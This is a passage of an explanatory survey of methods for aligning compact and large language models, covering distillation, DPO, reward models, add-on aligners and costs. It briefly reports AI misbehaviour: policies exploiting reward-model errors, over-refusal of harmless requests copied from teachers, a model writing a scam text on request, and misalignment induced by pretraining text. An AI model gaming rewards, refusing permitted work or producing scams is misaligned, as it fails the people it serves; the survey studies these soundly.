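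The researchers began with transcripts of Turing tests, in which a person talks to a human and a machine and guesses which is which. They had GPT-5 explain which features revealed the human, and reduced its explanations to 16 statements. GPT-5 then rated how well each statement described a dialogue, and the weighted sum of the ratings was the dialogue's human-likeness score. Brief, casual replies had the highest weight (1.37), followed by small typos and informal grammar (0.71). For training, the researchers had several models play patients in medical conversations and labelled the higher-scoring of two dialogues as preferred.

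All seven models improved, but Hasan and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of parameters and the gain. Most of the models followed similar paths. The two that gained most, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-14B, had also started with higher scores, and the researchers suggest that the starting point matters more than size. As with the game agents, it may have been easier for a model to learn more if it already showed some of the desired behaviour. In the RLHF studies, by contrast, the policy that started higher gained less.

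The goal also makes it likely that results vary little with model size. Writing short messages with a few typos takes little ability, so a model with 1 billion parameters can do it about as well as one with 72 billion. In Qwen2.5-14B, the statement about brief, casual replies changed most. If the goal had been to judge when a medical request is dangerous, results for the same seven models might have differed by size.

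The models came from several families and generations, so they differed in more than size. The number of pairs also stayed the same. The training curves show ten passes over the same data, and repeating labels does not replace collecting new ones, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models. After the tenth pass, most of the models were still improving but the 1-billion-parameter model was not, so longer training might have revealed an advantage for the larger models that the published curves don't show.

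### Drifting back to pretrained behaviour

A model that learns aligned behaviour quickly may also lose it quickly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that aligned models tended to revert to their pretraining behaviour when trained further. The aligned behaviour faded fast at first and then more slowly. The tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

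Their explanation is that pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment training, so further fine-tuning disrupts what the model learned in alignment training much more than what it learned in pretraining. A larger model could then need fewer labels to reach a given level of aligned behaviour but more to stay there when a customer fine-tunes it on new data. Studies that measure a model only at the end of its alignment training would miss this need for extra labels.

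## Building compact aligned models

Human feedback costs as much for a small model as for a large one, so developers of compact models (here, those with up to about 10 billion parameters) often get feedback from a larger model instead. In this method, called distillation, a small student model trains on the answers or judgements of a larger teacher model. For example, OpenAI's models wrote and rated the training data for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on simulated interactions.

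### Alignment from a teacher

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, turned the Mistral 7B base model into an assistant without any human annotation. They worked in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written 1.47 million conversations for a public dataset called UltraChat. A first model trained on all of them made capitalisation errors and began answers to questions such as how to clean a car with "I don't have personal experiences". The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out such replies and used the remaining 200,000 or so conversations for SFT.
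2. In another dataset, UltraFeedback, four models had answered each of 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 had rated the answers. The team took the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.
3. They trained the SFT model on these pairs with DPO.

A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Llama-2 70B Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. But Mistral AI's own instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B already scored 6.84, so a better base model accounts for much of this result. GPT-4 also both supplied the preference labels and judged the test, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favours models distilled from it.

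They also tested what each step contributed. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003.

| Training of the base model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the highest-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

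Without SFT, the model didn't learn the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate the speakers. It got worse when it imitated the best answers in UltraFeedback but improved when it learned to tell them from weaker ones. One pass of DPO added only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, well within the margin of error. Further passes produced a clear gain, although the model already ranked the training pairs almost perfectly after the first.

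Zephyr's results are evidence only about helpfulness, because the team did not train it for safety. When they asked it to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added that the message was for educational purposes.

Developers can put a model with half a billion parameters through the same stages on a single graphics processor, and can replace DPO with reinforcement learning. When a model this small is trained to imitate long answers, it may pick up their length without their content and fill its replies with repetition. Preference training can correct this if the judge doesn't reward length.

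### Copying style and copying knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), a few months before Zephyr, that small models copy a teacher's style much better than its knowledge. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

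The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the untrained LLaMA's answer also did in 13% of cases, the trained model's in 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT in 83%. But in one example, about a machine learning method, a trained model's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's and was completely wrong.

The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They also trained separate models on 6,000 short questions and answers of the same kind, which ChatGPT had written.

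| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

Training on conversations lowered both scores. Some of this loss may be due to format, because the test counts only exact matches and a chatty answer can contain the right name without matching. For the same reason, some of the gain from the short questions may come from learning to answer in a few words. The larger model benefited more from those 6,000 examples, closing 64% of its gap to ChatGPT, compared with 36% for the smaller one.

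Gudibande and colleagues also suggest that a model can learn to guess by imitating a teacher model that knows more. If the student model has never learned who sang a certain song, training it to give the teacher's correct answer may teach it to name a singer confidently whenever it sees such a question. Training on more conversations did not solve the problem, while using a larger base model steadily improved the results.

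Their objection applies much less to harmlessness. The student models wrote less toxic text after training because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a developer with an equally good base model can easily copy another model's persona and behaviour.

They used only SFT and noted that training on the teacher's feedback might work better. Zephyr used such feedback but still scored lower than Llama-2 70B Chat on MMLU (61.4% vs. 69.8%) and was much weaker than commercial models in mathematics and coding.

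### Which model should supply the wrong answers

DPO also needs answers to reject. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that a smaller model's mistakes generally work better than the student's own, even though the student's own mistakes are the ones it needs to stop making.

The researchers used four sizes of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 as students. Each student first learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 programming problems. It was then trained with DPO on about 24,000 other problems, where the preferred answer was a GPT-4o solution that passed all the problem's tests and the rejected answer was a program that failed at least one. For each student, they varied only the model that wrote the failed programs. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions to 5,000 new problems, averaged over four attempts.

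| Student | Before training | After imitation | DPO with the original student's failures | DPO with a smaller model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.9 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 50.4 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 56.5 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 59.8 | 65.2 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

The last column shows the best smaller model for each student, but in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model, the smaller model's failures worked better than the student's own. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the best source of failures was a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Failures that the student wrote after the imitation stage were the worst source, lowering its score to 52.7%.

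One of the paper's examples suggests why. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, so it fails only if every number is negative. DPO makes the rejected program less probable. Rejecting the first program steers the student away from a wrong idea, but rejecting the second also discourages most of a correct solution. After imitating good solutions, a student is more likely to make the second kind of mistake.

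Cai and colleagues express this with two quantities. For a given source of rejected answers, a is how strongly the answers push the student along the direction that improves its performance, either forwards or backwards, and c is the share of that push that goes backwards. Both are measured relative to some other source. The net benefit is proportional to

a × (1 − 2c).

A source with a = 1 and c = 0.1 has a net benefit of 0.8. A source that pushes twice as hard (a = 2) but has c = 0.4 has a net benefit of only 0.4. Nobody can observe a and c directly, so the researchers tested the idea by varying which failures they used to train a 14-billion-parameter student. They drew eight failures per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student solved 63.1% of the new problems after training mostly on the failures to which it assigned the lowest probability, and 61.9% after training mostly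 on those to which it assigned the highest.

The 7-billion-parameter student scored about the same whether the rejected programs were written for the same problem (58.5%) or for other problems (58.7%). With meaningless text in their place, it scored 57.4%. At this size, DPO seems to have taught the student to avoid a general kind of bad code more than particular errors. The 72-billion-parameter student did benefit from matching, scoring 67.5% with matching programs and 66.4% with mismatched ones.

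Because the students belong to one model family, the results also show the effect of size. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model overtook the untrained 32-billion one and came close to the untrained 72-billion one. When both were trained, the 72-billion-parameter model still led the smallest by 9.0 points, down from 11.9 before training. This matches the InstructGPT pattern, here on a test with objective answers.

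The results in mathematics were less consistent. On two years of the AIME, a high-school competition, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.2% with failures from its original version, and 16.7%, 22.9% and 11.7% with failures from three smaller models. These exams contain only 60 problems in total, so chance could explain much of the variation.

Code and mathematics also have answers that a program can check. For teaching tact, the most useful rejected answers may be ones that are nearly right. Still, Melikidze and colleagues got good results on general requests using rejected answers from a very small model, so the benefit of rejected answers from weak models may extend beyond code.

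### Small reward models

Better data has also made small reward models competitive with much larger ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million public ones. Human annotators did only a small part of the selection.

The annotators first checked a set of pairs using search engines and other tools. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked set. Where the reward model was wrong or had low confidence, a program fetched similar pairs from the unchecked data. Language models then labelled these pairs, with human-checked examples in the prompt.

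The program fetched 8 × (1 − p) new pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the right choice. If p was 0.5 or less, it fetched all 8. A probability of 0.95 led to one new pair and a probability of 0.6 to four. This form of active selection targeted the reward model's weak points. After eight cycles and about a million pairs, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

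The models based on Qwen3 had these average scores on seven tests of judging:

| Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| 4 billion | 77.8 |
| 8 billion | 79.3 |

The new reward model with 1.7 billion parameters outscored the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8. The team's earlier Llama-based model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.1, while a new Llama-based model with 3 billion scored 77.1. The curated data evidently made up for a large difference in size.

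With the data held fixed, larger models still did better, but the gains shrank. Starting from the smallest model, successive doublings of the parameter count added about 2.9, 2.1, and 1.5 points.

High scores on such tests don't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Gao and colleagues found that policies exploit the errors of smaller reward models sooner, which a test on fixed pairs of answers can't reveal. Liu and colleagues found that raising a reward model's score on one popular test, RewardBench, from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve its scores on other tests.

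### Add-ons for a larger model

A compact model can also correct a larger one while the larger one writes. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) calls such an add-on a residual aligner. The large model proposes several candidates for the next word fragment, and the add-on helps to choose between them. The combined probability is

combined(fragment) = large(fragment) × small(fragment) / Z,

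where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the large model would begin with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. If the add-on gives them 20% and 80%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the combined model begins with "Sorry" 73% of the time.

This method trains only the add-on, and several add-ons for different purposes can share one large model. But the add-on can't introduce an answer that the large model would never generate. The two models must also split text into the same tokens, which in practice limits the method to models from one family.

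The experiments used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, with a correction for length. The add-on is listed as having 1 billion parameters in the results but 3 billion in the description of the experiment.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6% | 65.3% |
| SFT with add-on | 61.1% | 66.7% |
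| DPO | 68.0% | 73.1% |
| DPO with add-on | 72.2% | 79.9% |

The add-on helped in both cases, but it could not replace DPO on the full model. Each score comes from 300 prompts and has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the smaller gains are individually uncertain. However, results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were in the same direction.

Larger add-ons did better, but across sizes from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the average improvement was only 2.4% in the Llama family and 2.1% in the Qwen family. Choosing between a large model's suggestions may require less ability than writing a good answer. Size mattered more in MATRIX, where the simulator had to work out the consequences of an answer, and the 30-billion-parameter version gave much better feedback than the smaller ones.

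Training an add-on takes 0.75 units of computation by the paper's own measure, while DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model takes 8, about 10.7 times as much (the paper's figure is 13.33). However, the add-on increases the computation needed for serving, because both models must run for every word fragment.

### Alignment data in pretraining

All these methods begin after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding more documents about misaligned AI made the models behave notably worse. Adding more about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

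Such documents describe good behaviour but don't require a response from the model, so they count as neither examples nor preference labels. A model pretrained on them might need fewer labels later, but a count of labels wouldn't show why. Ji and colleagues observed that models tend to drift back towards their pretraining, which might do less harm to this model because it would drift towards better behaviour. The method is of little use to a developer who downloads a finished base model, as the Zephyr team did. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether compact models benefit more than large ones.

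### Needless caution and long conversations

A student model can copy its teacher's excessive caution along with its good behavior. In a mild case, the Zephyr team had to filter out disclaimers about personal experience. A more serious problem is refusing harmless requests, as Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA 7B did after training on many safety examples. A measure of toxicity would not detect these refusals.

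Compact models also remain weak in conversations where information builds up. Tunstall and colleagues chose one exchange to illustrate Zephyr's improved arithmetic. A company invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second, and the model correctly gives a total of $12,000. When asked to extend the pattern to a third year, the model works out that the company will invest $2,000, but it repeats $12,000 as the three-year total instead of adding the $2,000 to get $14,000.

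This problem persists in newer compact models. Qwen3-8B still failed in most HICO-Bench cases after training designed for such conversations. A compact model that behaves well on ordinary requests may also still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

### What compactness saves

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant with the amounts of data used for Zephyr. The following prices are invented. A conversation written by the teacher model costs 2 cents, and writing and grading an answer costs 1 cent. A human comparison costs $1, and an hour on one graphics processor costs $2. Generating a million word fragments costs 10 cents with a 7-billion-parameter model and $1 with a 70-billion-parameter model. The assistant answers 10 million requests a month and generates 500 fragments per answer.

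It costs $29,400 for the teacher model to write all 1.47 million conversations, including those the company later discards. Grading four answers to each of 64,000 prompts costs $2,560, while one human comparison per prompt would cost $64,000. Training the small model in two stages of four hours on 16 processors costs $256. Training the large model would cost about ten times as much.

| First-year cost | 7B, teacher's grades | 7B, human comparisons | 70B, teacher's grades |
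|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations from the teacher | $29,400 | $29,400 | $29,400 |
| Preference feedback | $2,560 | $64,000 | $2,560 |
| Training | $256 | $256 | $2,560 |
| Serving | $6,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $38,216 | $99,656 | $94,520 |

With the teacher's grades, the smaller model reduces the total cost by 60%, almost entirely because it is cheaper to serve, since feedback costs the same at both sizes. With a tenth of the traffic, the smaller model would cost $32,816 and the larger one $40,520, a saving of 19%. The teacher accounts for 84% of the compact model's budget in the table.

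Using a smaller model to write the rejected answers would hardly change this budget. Cai and colleagues estimate that a 0.5-billion-parameter model needs about a 24th of the computation of a 14-billion-parameter model to write them. In a timed test with eight candidates per problem, however, the smaller model took 1.22 processor hours and the larger one took 2.37. The fastest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.53 hours. At $2 an hour, even the fastest model saves less than $4 compared with the largest. The better reason to use a small model here is that training on its rejected answers produces a better student.

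The table leaves out the users' time. Suppose the compact model needs one more round than the large one in half of all requests, and each correction takes the user 30 seconds. The extra answers cost the company only $250 a month, so it still saves $4,250 a month on serving. But its users spend about 42,000 hours a month on these corrections, so the company saves about 10 cents for each of those hours.
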